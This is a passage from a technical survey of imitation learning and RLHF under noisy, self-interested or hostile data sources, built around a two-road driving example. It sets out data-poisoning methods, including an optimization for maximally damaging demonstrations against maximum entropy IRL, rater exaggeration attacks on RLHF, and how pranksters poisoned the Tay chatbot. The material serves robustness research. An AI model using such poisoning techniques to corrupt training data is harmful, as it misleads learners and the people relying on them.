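*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) treats the data as a mixture in which an unknown share α comes from an expert and the rest from a worse policy. Its method, RIL-Co, trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the learner's behavior, as GAIL does, but also puts demonstrations that look non-expert on the learner's side of the comparison, in a proportion λ. It uses a symmetric loss, in which the penalties for calling an example expert and for calling it non-expert always add up to the same constant. Examples on the wrong side of the comparison then cancel out and don't change which classifier is best.

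The cancellation leaves a classifier that separates expert from non-expert behavior, provided that

α − κ × (1 − λ) > 0,

where κ is the share of the learner's own behavior that is already expert. As training succeeds, κ approaches 1, so α must exceed 1 − λ. Tangkaratt and colleagues set λ to 0.5, and the expert must therefore supply more than half of the data. A larger λ would satisfy the inequality with a smaller expert share, but only if the learner already had a correct sample of the non-expert data.

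RIL-Co has to guess that sample, so it trains two classifiers on separate halves of the data. Each picks out non-expert examples for the other, which makes them less likely to reinforce their own mistakes. In tests on four simulated robots, the best of six saved versions of a policy provided 10,000 expert examples, and the other five provided up to 7,500 worse ones (43% of the total). RIL-Co did best when the share of worse examples was high, but GAIL tended to do better when there were none.

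The hostile drivers supply only 10% of the trips, so the condition on α holds comfortably, but the guesses are the weak point. When training starts, the learner picks roads at random, and South in clear weather is the choice that is rarest in the demonstrations relative to how often the learner makes it. The classifiers would therefore mark the honest drivers' slips as non-expert, but not the planted trips.

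### Why half is the limit

Suppose 50 drivers take North 88% of the time and another 50 take South 88% of the time. North may be the better route, and the drivers who favor South may be hostile ones imitating what honest drivers would do if South were better. Or South may be better, and the hostile drivers are the ones who favor North. The trip records are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only these records gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them. If hostile drivers outnumber honest ones, a majority rule picks the route the hostile drivers favor.

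The argument holds only if the bad data imitates a coherent alternative, which is why Hussein and colleagues' method could reject the random paths even when they made up three of the five. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) offers two ways to proceed when at most half the data is good. The learner can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, or use a small amount of verified data to choose the right answer. It can also combine the two by using a few trusted examples to choose from the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced lists of only rough estimates, so the final answer was inaccurate too.

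In fog, the list for the two roads would include both "North is better" and "South is better". If the company has three trusted drivers, each as reliable as the honest ones, and each makes one trip in fog, there is a 96% chance that at least two of them will take North.

### The share that matters

Discarding outliers would work in the two-road example only if honest drivers made most of the trips in fog. But 60% of the trips in fog are planted, even though those planted trips are only 1% of all trips.

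A common way to remove outliers is to fit a policy to all the data and drop the examples to which it assigns the lowest probability. The table lists the trips in the order this rule would drop them.

| Trip | Number | Probability under the fitted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, South | about 640 | 11% |
| Fog, North | 35 | 35% |
| Fog, South | 65 | 65% |
| Clear, North | about 5,260 | 89% |

If the learner drops 1% of all trips, to match the number of planted ones, it removes only honest slips in clear weather. If it drops more than about 11%, it also starts removing honest trips by North in fog. Trimming each kind of weather separately does harm with smaller cuts. Dropping the least likely 10% of foggy trips removes ten by North and none by South, which raises South's share of those that remain from 65% to 72%.

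Sojib and colleagues' GiB comes closer to the right level of detail because it evaluates parts of a demonstration separately. It first finds demonstrations that agree with the majority, then divides each one into subtasks and drops the subtasks that deviate most from the usual pattern. Like CAIL, it could treat a hostile driver's good and bad trips differently. But it classifies an action as inconsistent when the action differs from what the majority did in similar states, and the majority took South in fog.

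### Corruption budgets

Some methods assume a limit on the number of false examples, called a corruption budget, rather than a minimum share of honest demonstrators. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that tries one behavior per round and asks a person whether it was better than a fixed reference. An adversary sees each true answer and may flip it, but at most C times in total.

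A flipped answer does the most damage when the learner is very uncertain about the comparison. Ni and Lai therefore measure the learner's uncertainty u about each comparison before the answer arrives, and weight the answer by min(1, χ/u), where χ is a threshold. This limits how much any one answer can affect the estimate, so C flipped answers can shift it by at most χ × C. The learner widens its range of plausible rewards by that amount and plans using the wider range.

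A simulation with 6,000 rounds tested four attacks, including one that used knowledge of the true reward and one that steered the learner toward a chosen target. With 20 flipped answers, the method lost about half as much reward as a version that widened its range for the true reward without weighting the answers. A learner that ignored corruption sometimes lost less, but its range became unreliable. When the attack that used the true reward flipped 80 answers, or 1.3% of the total, the true reward fell outside that range at some point in every trial.

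The learner must be given a valid upper bound on C in advance. In the two-road example, a simple version of this approach keeps only the conclusions that hold whichever C trips are false. With C = 60, North's advantage in clear weather stays between 1.05 and 1.10, but either road could be better in fog, so the learner correctly leaves that question open. If the company underestimates C as 20, the learner confidently but wrongly concludes that South is better in fog, by between 0.13 and 0.73.

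Errors in rare situations can also matter more under Ni and Lai's objective, which is the average result among the worst outcomes, such as the worst fifth. An error concentrated in those outcomes can count up to five times as much as it would in an overall average, or up to 100 times as much if the objective covers only the worst 1%. The amount by which each flip weakens their guarantee grows in the same proportion.

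### Random, careless and coordinated corruption

Bad data can be random, with errors in no particular direction. It can come from careless attempts, in which people or programs try to do the task and fail, perhaps in similar ways. Or it can be coordinated, with many examples pointing to the same wrong conclusion. A majority rule works best against random errors and worst against coordinated ones, but random errors are the easiest to produce in a laboratory.

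Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, tested their method mainly on random errors. The method scores how unusual each recorded state and action is and treats the more typical half as clean. It then trains diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step, to repair an unusual action using its state or an unusual state using its action. On a task in which a robot arm picks up an object, with noise in 20% of the states and actions, repair raised the success rate from 44% to 91%. When the method treated 40% of the data as clean instead of half, success fell to 33%, apparently because too little remained to learn from.

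The researchers designed the filter to keep rare actions that can be essential, such as closing the gripper. But it evaluates each action without using the state in which it was taken. In the example of the two roads, a filter of this kind might flag South as unusual in any weather and replace it with North. That would undo the attack, but it would also erase honest evidence that South was better in fog.

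*Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) deliberately excludes errors that average out to zero. In its main setting, 30 of 130 demonstrations show a plausible but wrong way to do the task, such as releasing an object in the wrong place. These errors are much closer to what the hostile drivers do. However, the study removes the influence of bad demonstrations after someone has identified them, so its learner does not have to find them.

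| Work | Bad data in the experiments | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hussein and colleagues | Opposite actions, missing ingredients, random paths | Coordinated in effect, careless, random |
| Liu and colleagues | Extreme or random actions at random moments | Random |
| Tangkaratt and colleagues | Partly trained policies; one test with added noise | Careless, random |
| Sojib and colleagues | Mistakes by five people new to the robot; imitations of such mistakes | Careless |
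| Chen, Yong and Sun | Noise added to states and actions | Mostly random |
| Ni and Lai | Flipped answers, some chosen to mislead | Random and coordinated |
| *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* | A consistent wrong way to do the task | Coordinated, but already identified |

Hussein and colleagues' reversed demonstrations resemble those of a hostile demonstrator, but they are easy to spot because they are wrong from beginning to end. None of the imitation experiments included demonstrators who behaved well almost everywhere but misled the learner in one rare situation, and none used optimization to search for the most damaging demonstrations.

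### Making the assumption checkable

A company cannot tell from the total number of trips whether honest drivers are in the majority in fog, but it can begin by counting drivers. The hostile drivers made six foggy trips each, while the honest ones averaged less than half a foggy trip each. There could be an innocent reason for the difference, since some people live in foggy places, but it shows that the 100 foggy trips represent far fewer than 100 independent opinions. Limiting each driver to one vote per kind of weather would help, as long as one person could not open several accounts.

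Assigning the trips would help more. The attack works because the hostile drivers choose when to go out. If the company asked 21 randomly selected drivers to make one foggy trip each, about two would be hostile, and the chance that most of the trips went by South would be about 0.1%. The share of honest drivers would then be about the same in fog as overall. Putting each question to several people protects human feedback in the same way, provided they answer independently. Ni and Lai's learner gets only one answer about each behavior it tries, so it cannot make this check and depends on its budget.

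Trusted data can test the assumption directly. Suppose the company's own drivers make ten trips in fog and take North on at least eight. If the 35% in the pooled data were the true rate for honest drivers, this would happen about once in 200 tries. The company would then know that something was wrong with the foggy data, but not necessarily which drivers were responsible. Making ten trips is easy, but repeating them for every combination of weather, hour and road surface is impractical, and an attacker who knows which combinations the company tests can choose another.

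## Demonstrators who know that they are being learned from

Drivers who know that a learner is studying their trips may drive differently, to help it or to influence what it learns. One theorem shows that a learner risks little by ignoring the teaching efforts of demonstrators who share its goal. Another shows that when goals conflict, no learner can remove every incentive to mislead it without sometimes serving the group badly.

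### Teaching as a cooperative game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models teaching as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, determined by a reward function that only the human knows. The robot's ignorance lowers the payoff for both, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Acting efficiently is often a poor way to teach. For example, someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible does not show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

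In this game, standard IRL is the robot's best response to a human who acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a human can often do better. In their example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

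Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), whereas a human who ignores the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

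Simulations on a grid gave the same result. A robot using maximum entropy IRL watched either an expert, who went straight to the best spot and stayed there, or an instructive demonstrator, who might visit several good spots. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the instructive demonstrations. These demonstrations worked best when the robot assumed a moderate β. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing from behavior, and at a very high β many reward functions predict the same path. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger versions of the game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that the human's best behavior still included teaching.

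People also change their behavior when they teach. Ho and colleagues asked volunteers to move to one of three goals on a grid, either for their own reward or to show a partner where the reward was. Volunteers could approach two of the goals by a more or a less revealing route. For these goals, those showing a partner took the more revealing route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those moving for their own reward.

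### Why a literal reading is safer

A learner that doesn't know whether its demonstrator is teaching must decide whether to assume that she is. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the two possible mistakes. A literal learner assumes that the demonstrator is literal, meaning that she simply pursues her goal. A pedagogic learner assumes that she is teaching, meaning that she chooses behavior that informs a literal learner.

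They illustrate the difference with a robot learning whether it may cross the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person uses each half the time, but a teaching person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts from even odds and sees someone on the pavement, as a literal learner it puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at two thirds, while as a pedagogic learner it is certain. That certainty is unjustified if the person was not teaching.

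The table gives the average squared error of each learner's probability, where 0 is perfect.

| | Teaching demonstrator | Literal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic learner | 0 | 0.25 |
| Literal learner | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Taking a teacher literally costs 0.06, and taking a literal person for a teacher costs 0.25. Milli and Dragan prove that the order is never the other way round, whatever the task, as long as demonstrator and learner share a payoff. Let U(H, R) be that payoff for a demonstrator H and a learner R. Call the literal pair H₀ and R₀, and the teaching demonstrator and pedagogic learner H₁ and R₁. The proof has three steps:

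1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the learner's best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a teaching demonstrator does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal demonstrator does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the learner's best response to H₀.

Together, the last two steps give U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), which is the claim. The demonstrator need not be a good teacher, since step 2 only requires that her teaching not make things worse. The learner, however, must respond in the best possible way to the demonstrator it assumes.

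### The test with 60 participants

Milli and Dragan tested whether the ranking holds for real people, using data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 participants. Each participant crossed a grid to reach a goal. The grid had tiles of three colors, and each color was either safe or lost the participant two points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned the points scored by a second person, who would watch their moves and then cross a different grid. This group tended to pass through several safe colors and loop back over them, which was unnecessary for reaching the goal.

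The learner had to guess which of the eight reward functions each participant had. As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic learner with literal participants did significantly worse than a literal learner with participants who were trying to teach. Surprisingly, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with participants who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where the demonstrators followed the teaching model exactly, the pedagogic learner did better, as expected from step 1.

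Real participants did not follow the model so closely. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people in the literal group, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest behaved literally, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic learner would still have been ahead at 90%. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unidentified departures from the model.

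Milli and Dragan show that a model of human teaching can predict behavior better and still be worse for inferring goals. In their example, the data contain three choices by people with goal A and six by people with goal B. A third of the choices in each group are ambiguous, and the others reveal the goal. One model matches these proportions exactly. Another wrongly predicts that people with goal B make the ambiguous choice two thirds of the time, and it makes the nine choices only a quarter as probable as the accurate model does. After an ambiguous choice, the accurate model gives the two goals equal probability, while the inaccurate one gives B a probability of two thirds. B was the true goal in two of the three ambiguous cases, so the inaccurate model infers goals better. Its error happens to offset the learner's other mistake of assuming that both goals are equally common.

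A pedagogic learner can do well when the teachers are programs. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) paired artificial teachers with artificial learners. When the teacher tried to teach and the learner expected teaching, the pair learned to reach every goal twice as fast as the pair that did neither. The weakness in Milli and Dragan's experiment therefore seems to be the model of people, rather than the assumption that the demonstrator is teaching.

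### Where the proof needs a shared goal

Steps 1 and 3 concern only the learner's choice of response, so they hold whatever the demonstrator wants. Step 2 assumes that the demonstrator and learner share a payoff. Milli and Dragan do not consider opposed payoffs, and the derivation that follows is not in their paper.

Let U now be the learner's payoff alone, and let the demonstrator receive −U, so that she gains whatever the learner loses. She still chooses H₁ to improve on literal behavior against a literal learner, but an improvement for her now means

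−U(H₁, R₀) ≥ −U(H₀, R₀), and therefore U(H₁, R₀) ≤ U(H₀, R₀).

The learner does worse when the demonstrator improves her own outcome. This reverses step 2, so the theorem no longer establishes how U(H₁, R₀) compares with U(H₀, R₁), and we can't use it to tell which mistake is worse.

Suppose a learner in the two-road example initially thinks each road is equally likely to be the better one, then sees a single trip in fog and guesses which is better. A literal learner guesses the road the driver took, while a suspicious learner expects the driver to be deceptive and guesses the other road. The table shows how often each learner is right.

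| | Honest driver | Deceiver who always takes the worse road |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious learner | 12% | 100% |
| Literal learner | 88% | 0% |

Here a learner that trusts a deceiver is right 0% of the time, while one that suspects an honest driver is right 12% of the time. If the deceiver takes the worse road only 80% of the time, trusting her is right 20% of the time, and suspecting an honest driver becomes the worse mistake. So a learner that doesn't know whether the demonstrator is trying to help it can't rely on a literal reading as the safe default.

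Reasoning further ahead doesn't help the learner either when payoffs are opposed. A deceiver who faces a suspicious learner does best to drive honestly, which makes the literal reading correct again, and this cycle can repeat forever. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's worst case, the learner can't guarantee itself better than a coin toss. When the goal is shared, by contrast, each additional level of "she knows that I know" leaves the pair at least as well off in theory.

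### Raters with conflicting goals

Most people who try to steer a learner want it to put their own preferences first, not to fail. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem with raters instead of demonstrators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters say which of two behaviors they prefer, and the learner infers rewards from their answers and trains a policy to maximize them. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, with weights that differ between raters. The learner's objective is to find the policy with the highest average reward across all raters. A rater who knows this can answer as if her weights were different.

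A small example shows why she might. Rater 1 cares only about shade on a route, and rater 2 only about speed. Route A has half a unit of each, and route B has three quarters of a unit of shade and no speed. If both raters are honest, A has the higher total reward, 1 to 0.75. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike speed as much as she likes shade, her reported dislike cancels rater 2's preference, and only shade counts. The learner then picks B, and her own reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had already found a similar incentive in standard RLHF. It showed that standard RLHF combines differing preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every option a voter ranks below it. A voter can therefore help her favorite by ranking its closest rival last.

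One rater can do much more damage by exaggerating how much they care about a feature that nobody values. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a construction, illustrated here with five raters, each of whom can report a weight vector of length at most 1. Four raters care only about speed, with a weight of 0.25 each, and the fifth cares only about shade, with a weight of 1. Route A has almost 10 units of speed and nothing else. Route B has 0.1 units of shade and very slightly more units of blue road signs than A has of speed. With honest reports, A is worth about 10 in total and B is worth 0.1.

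The fifth rater now reports a weight of 1 on blue signs and 0 on everything else. B appears to be worth slightly more than A, so the learner chooses B. The true total falls from about 10 to 0.1, all of which goes to her. More data wouldn't help, because the learner has already estimated her false weights perfectly. Kleine Buening and colleagues bring the loss as close as they like to the maximum by making the amount of shade even smaller. They prove this for one existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximizes a cautious estimate of the raters' combined reward.

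The lie succeeds partly because the other four raters have mild preferences, whose combined weight is no more than the maximum for a single rater. If each of them had a weight of 1 on speed, A would be worth nearly 40 and the exaggeration would fail. This example is a worst case, but mild preferences are common enough in practice that a learner can't assume the majority feels strongly about everything.

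### What honesty costs

A method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by misreporting her weights, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that every strategyproof method with k raters loses at least (k − 1)/k in its worst case, when average rewards are scaled so that the best policy scores about 1. This lower bound is 0.8 with five raters and 0.99 with a hundred.

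The proof applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s, to RLHF. Under this theorem, if at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use a lottery is a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favorite. Any election can be written as an RLHF problem by making each candidate an action with its own feature. A strategyproof RLHF method would therefore also be a strategyproof voting rule, and so a dictatorship, unless it only ever chose between two options.

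Suppose rater 1 is the dictator. Her favorite action is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, while a second action is worth almost 1 to her and 1 to everyone else. The dictatorship picks her favorite, which earns an average reward of about 1/k, while the second action would have earned almost 1. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule with a lottery must be a random mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two candidates, which implies the same worst-case loss.

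### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that the feature averages of the available policies fill a box, so a policy can have more or less of any feature without affecting the others. A separate majority vote can then decide whether to have more or less of each feature, and a majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie. An election breaks this assumption, because choosing one candidate means rejecting the rest.

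Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

1. For each rater, find the weights that make her answers most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE), and draw a confidence region around them.
2. Consider every way of picking one set of weights from each rater's region, and for each of these combinations take the median of every weight across the raters.
3. Choose the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst case over all those medians.

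Suppose five raters report weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 100 on some feature. The mean is 20.28 and the median is 0.4. If the last rater's true weight is 0.6, an honest report would have made both the mean and the median 0.4. Her exaggeration multiplies the mean by about 50 but doesn't change the median. She could report a low number and pull the median down as far as 0.3, but she wants it higher.

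With exact knowledge of the reported weights, honesty is always a best strategy. With a finite number of answers, it is only approximately so, because an estimation error can give a weight near zero the wrong sign. Leaving out logarithmic terms, a rater can gain at most a constant times

κ × √(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of answers per rater, and κ is large if the comparisons she judged reveal little about some of the policies the learner might choose. If all raters are honest, the policy's shortfall is at most a constant times

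√(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n),

where κ* measures the same gap for the best policy only. The factor k in the second term makes extra raters costly. To keep that term from growing when the number of raters doubles, the company needs four times as many answers from each of them.

The first term shrinks as raters are added only if the median of their weights approaches the mean. That is a reasonable assumption when preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not when they are lopsided. If 60% of raters prefer North by 0.1 and 40% prefer South by 1, the mean favors South by 0.34 and the median favors North by 0.1, however many raters there are. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel, even when they are sincere. The guarantees also assume that rewards are linear in features the designer already knows and that noisy answers follow the β formula. Kleine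 Buening and colleagues prove their guarantees but report no experiments.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find a related way to remove the incentive to exaggerate when the learner only has to choose between pairs of options. If the learner decides each pair by a vote that records which option each rater prefers but not how strongly, raters gain nothing by exaggerating. Standard RLHF comes close to such a vote if each rater always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. If a rater's answers vary, she can again gain by exaggerating. For example, a rater who would truthfully give an answer 60% of the time can give it every time, raising her net influence on that question from 0.2 votes to 1.

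A simple rule of this kind lets a randomly chosen rater decide each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss relative to the best policy has no limit, because a small group may care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. On four datasets of real choices (about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems), however, the rule lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

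Other methods reward honesty directly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) seeks a rule for weighting crowd workers so that honest feedback earns them more long-term influence or payment than misreporting.

### From labels to trips

Demonstrators with conflicting goals face the same temptation as raters. Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's theorem to them by treating each demonstrated trajectory as a vote. They also show how to compute the best lie quickly when the learner matches feature averages. With N demonstrators, the ideal misleading demonstration has the feature totals

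N × (the totals she wants the learner to have) − (the sum of everyone else's totals).

If five drivers each supply an equal share of the foggy trips and four of them take South 12% of the time, the fifth can't make the learner take South half the time. She would need to take it on 5 × 50% − 4 × 12% = 202% of her trips. Even if she takes it on every trip, the learner will take it only about 30% of the time. Demonstrations limit how extreme one driver's evidence can be, but a reported weight has no such limit unless the designer sets a maximum. The limit on demonstrations disappears if she can add as many trips as she wants, as the hostile drivers do in fog.

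A driver who misleads the learner by taking the worse road also has to sit through the trip, whereas a rater loses nothing by giving a false answer. Suppose that rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and that the demonstrator cares w times as much about her own choice as about the learner's. In a single choice, by lying she loses at least w and gains at most M, so she has no reason to lie if w is larger than M. Fickinger and colleagues find that smaller losses also discourage lying. In a three-way vote with three voters, the share of preferences that give a voter a reason to vote strategically falls from a third to a ninth when her own choice counts as much as the outcome. In their grid world, however, a self-interested demonstrator became honest only when w was above about 100.

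In the two-road example, this suggests that the hostile drivers' own losses from misleading trips offer little protection, because the drivers bear those losses only once, however many cars later follow the learner's advice. An earlier paper by Fickinger and colleagues makes the general point that the more often the robot will act, the less relative weight demonstrators give their own actions.

The most important difference is that drivers choose their own situations by deciding when to go out. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, the company decides which comparisons a rater sees, so she cannot affect κ. A median over drivers, like a limit of one vote each, would still favor North in fog if the honest trips there came from different drivers. But one trip per driver is very little evidence of her preferences, so the pessimistic version's confidence regions would include both signs for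 nearly everyone, and it would hedge by taking each road half the time.

### Self-interest and sabotage

Strategyproof methods remove the incentive to lie for people who want a good outcome for themselves. A driver who lives on North and wants less traffic there is such a person, if the learner counts her wish for quiet among the preferences it serves. A saboteur wants a bad outcome for everyone else. Giving her a reason to be honest does not help, because acting on her true preferences would already do harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their problem from research on adversarial corruption, which assumes nothing about motives and instead sets a corruption budget, a limit on how much of the data is false.

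The median does limit what a saboteur can do, though for a different reason than strategyproofness. If four honest raters report 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and a saboteur reports −100, the median is 0.3, which still has the right sign. If two saboteurs report −100 and three honest raters report 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the median is 0.2. If three of the five raters are saboteurs, the median is −100. A single saboteur can decide the median's sign if the honest raters are evenly divided between positive and negative.

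Incentives for honesty also work less well against sabotage. Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for such remarks. Those consequences would probably have stopped the pranksters, who only wanted entertainment, but they would not stop someone who had stolen the accounts or who valued the damage more than the job. A scheme that rewards honesty with influence could even help a patient saboteur, who can answer truthfully until her answers carry enough weight and then lie on the one question she cares about.

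## Hostile demonstrations in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

A saboteur who can add only a few demonstrations wants each to do as much damage as possible without attracting attention. In a University of Waterloo thesis, Alipanah formulated this as an optimization problem and tested the solutions on maximum entropy IRL, which fits a reward function by matching the demonstrators' feature totals. The hostile demonstrations did far more harm than random ones, but the limit meant to keep them inconspicuous was often very loose.

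### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants the learner's final policy to earn as little as possible under the true reward. It knows how the environment works, the true reward weights w and how the expert behaves. Alipanah gives it full knowledge to find the worst case. The attacker supplies a fraction δ of the demonstrations but cannot alter the learning algorithm. To avoid detection, it keeps its feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's. The expert is imperfect and chooses actions by the β formula.

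The attacker plans in terms of xₜ(s, a), the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t. It solves

minimize Σ xₜ(s, a) × w · φ(s), summed over all steps, states and actions,

subject to ‖Σ xₜ(s, a) × φ(s) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

The first line is the attacker's own average reward, and the second is the similarity limit. Further constraints ensure the plan is possible in the environment, for example by requiring the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of having just arrived there. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. Dividing xₜ(s, a) by the total for state s at step t gives the probability of each action, and the attacker follows these probabilities to produce its trajectories.

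Fickinger and colleagues had already built a solver to search for trajectories that mislead maximum entropy IRL, but they built it for a self-interested demonstrator rather than one trying to sabotage the learner.

As a baseline, Alipanah used a demonstrator that acts at random within the same similarity limit. Both kinds of trajectory are allowed to differ from the expert's by up to the same amount, so any extra harm from the hostile ones must come from their purpose.

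### The most that exact matching can lose

The attacker aims to lower the learner's average total reward. Alipanah proves that minimizing the attacker's own reward also minimizes the learner's if the learner exactly matches the feature expectations of the mixed data.

1. The mixed data have feature expectations (1 − δ) × μ(expert) + δ × μ(attacker).
2. The learner's policy has the same feature expectations, because it matches them.
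3. Multiplying by w gives V(learner) = (1 − δ) × V(expert) + δ × V(attacker).

The attacker controls only the last term, so it does the most harm by making its own reward as low as possible. The equation also limits the damage, although the thesis does not draw this consequence. Subtracting both sides from V(expert) gives

loss = δ × (V(expert) − V(attacker)) ≤ δ × ‖w‖ × ε.

With δ = 0.1, ‖w‖ = 10 and ε = 1, the loss is at most 1. A tenth of the demonstrations has at most a tenth of the influence. The argument does not depend on entropy, so it applies to any learner that matches the mixed features exactly, including Abbeel and Ng's.

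Total reward is a poor measure of an attack on a rare situation. By this measure, the hostile drivers in the two-road example would not count as attackers. They take the better road slightly more often than the honest drivers, so the formula gives a loss of 0.1 × (0.88 − 0.90) = −0.002 per trip, a tiny gain. Yet they make the learner favor South in fog. Alipanah's attacker would instead focus on clear weather, where nearly all the trips are.

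### Training a new policy on the inferred reward

In the experiments, the learner inferred a reward function and then trained a new policy from scratch to maximize it, rather than keeping the policy that matched the data. The bound on the loss does not cover the new policy, because a small change in the inferred reward can change which action is best.

Suppose that in clear weather the honest drivers take North 88% of the time and the attackers always take South. Taking North earns a reward of 1 and taking South earns 0. The table compares each learner's average reward with an honest driver's average of 0.88.

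| Hostile share of trips | Learner that matches the mix | Learner that maximizes the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | North 51% of the time, loses 0.37 | Always North, gains 0.12 |
| 44% | North 49% of the time, loses 0.39 | Always South, loses 0.88 |

Adding two percentage points of hostile trips hardly affects the learner that matches the mix, but it turns the other learner's small gain into the largest possible loss. Retraining can therefore remove the damage or more than double it.

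The risk grows if the new policy has to work in a different environment. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small differences between the learned and true rewards, so performance can't be guaranteed without knowing the environment. *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for the imitation software library that Alipanah used, contains a harmless example. In its version of CliffWorld, a grid with a cliff, wind pushes the agent toward the row that contains the goal. The learned reward is almost as high in the cell next to the goal as at the goal itself, because the wind will soon carry the agent to the goal. The resulting policy visits nearly the same states as the expert. Without the wind, a policy trained on that reward might stop one cell short.

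Retraining can also fail without an attack. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from comparisons between pieces of behavior, then froze each reward and trained a new policy on it. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons improved that policy but made the new ones worse. The researchers suspect that most of the comparisons then involved good behavior, so the reward gave little guidance to an untrained policy.

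In a small world with two rooms, the original policies mostly stayed in the rewarding room. Their behavior therefore put almost no constraint on the learned reward in the other room, where it sometimes had false peaks. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse. Averaging five separately trained reward models solved the problem in that world. McKinney and colleagues studied comparisons rather than demonstrations, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness, as the hostile drivers do in fog.

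### CliffWorld and Four Rooms

Alipanah tested the attack in two grid worlds. The agent has to walk around a cliff to reach a goal in CliffWorld, and find narrow passages between rooms in Four Rooms. Every dataset held 1,000 trajectories, so at δ = 0.1, 900 came from the expert and 100 were hostile or random. Alipanah then inferred a reward, trained a new policy on it, and measured that policy's average return under the true reward.

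According to the laboratory's code repository, CL2-UWaterloo's *Adversarial Attacks on Maximum Entropy IRL*, the features are state visitation frequencies, so each cell has its own reward weight and the limit on the loss can be calculated for both worlds. Because all trajectories have the same length, only each cell's difference from the ordinary reward of −1 per step affects this limit. In CliffWorld, the reward is 11 higher at the goal and 9 lower at each of the five cliff cells, which gives ‖w‖ ≈ 23, compared with about 3 in Four Rooms.

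| | CliffWorld | Four Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the goal | +10 | +1 |
| Reward in danger | −10 in each cliff cell | −3 in one hazardous cell |
| Reward for any other step | −1 | −1 |
| Steps per trajectory | 10 | 50 |
| Repetitions with different random seeds | 30 | 24 |
| Largest ε in the poisoning tests | 10 | 30 |
| Largest loss under exact matching, with δ = 0.1 and ε = 1 | about 2.3 | about 0.3 |

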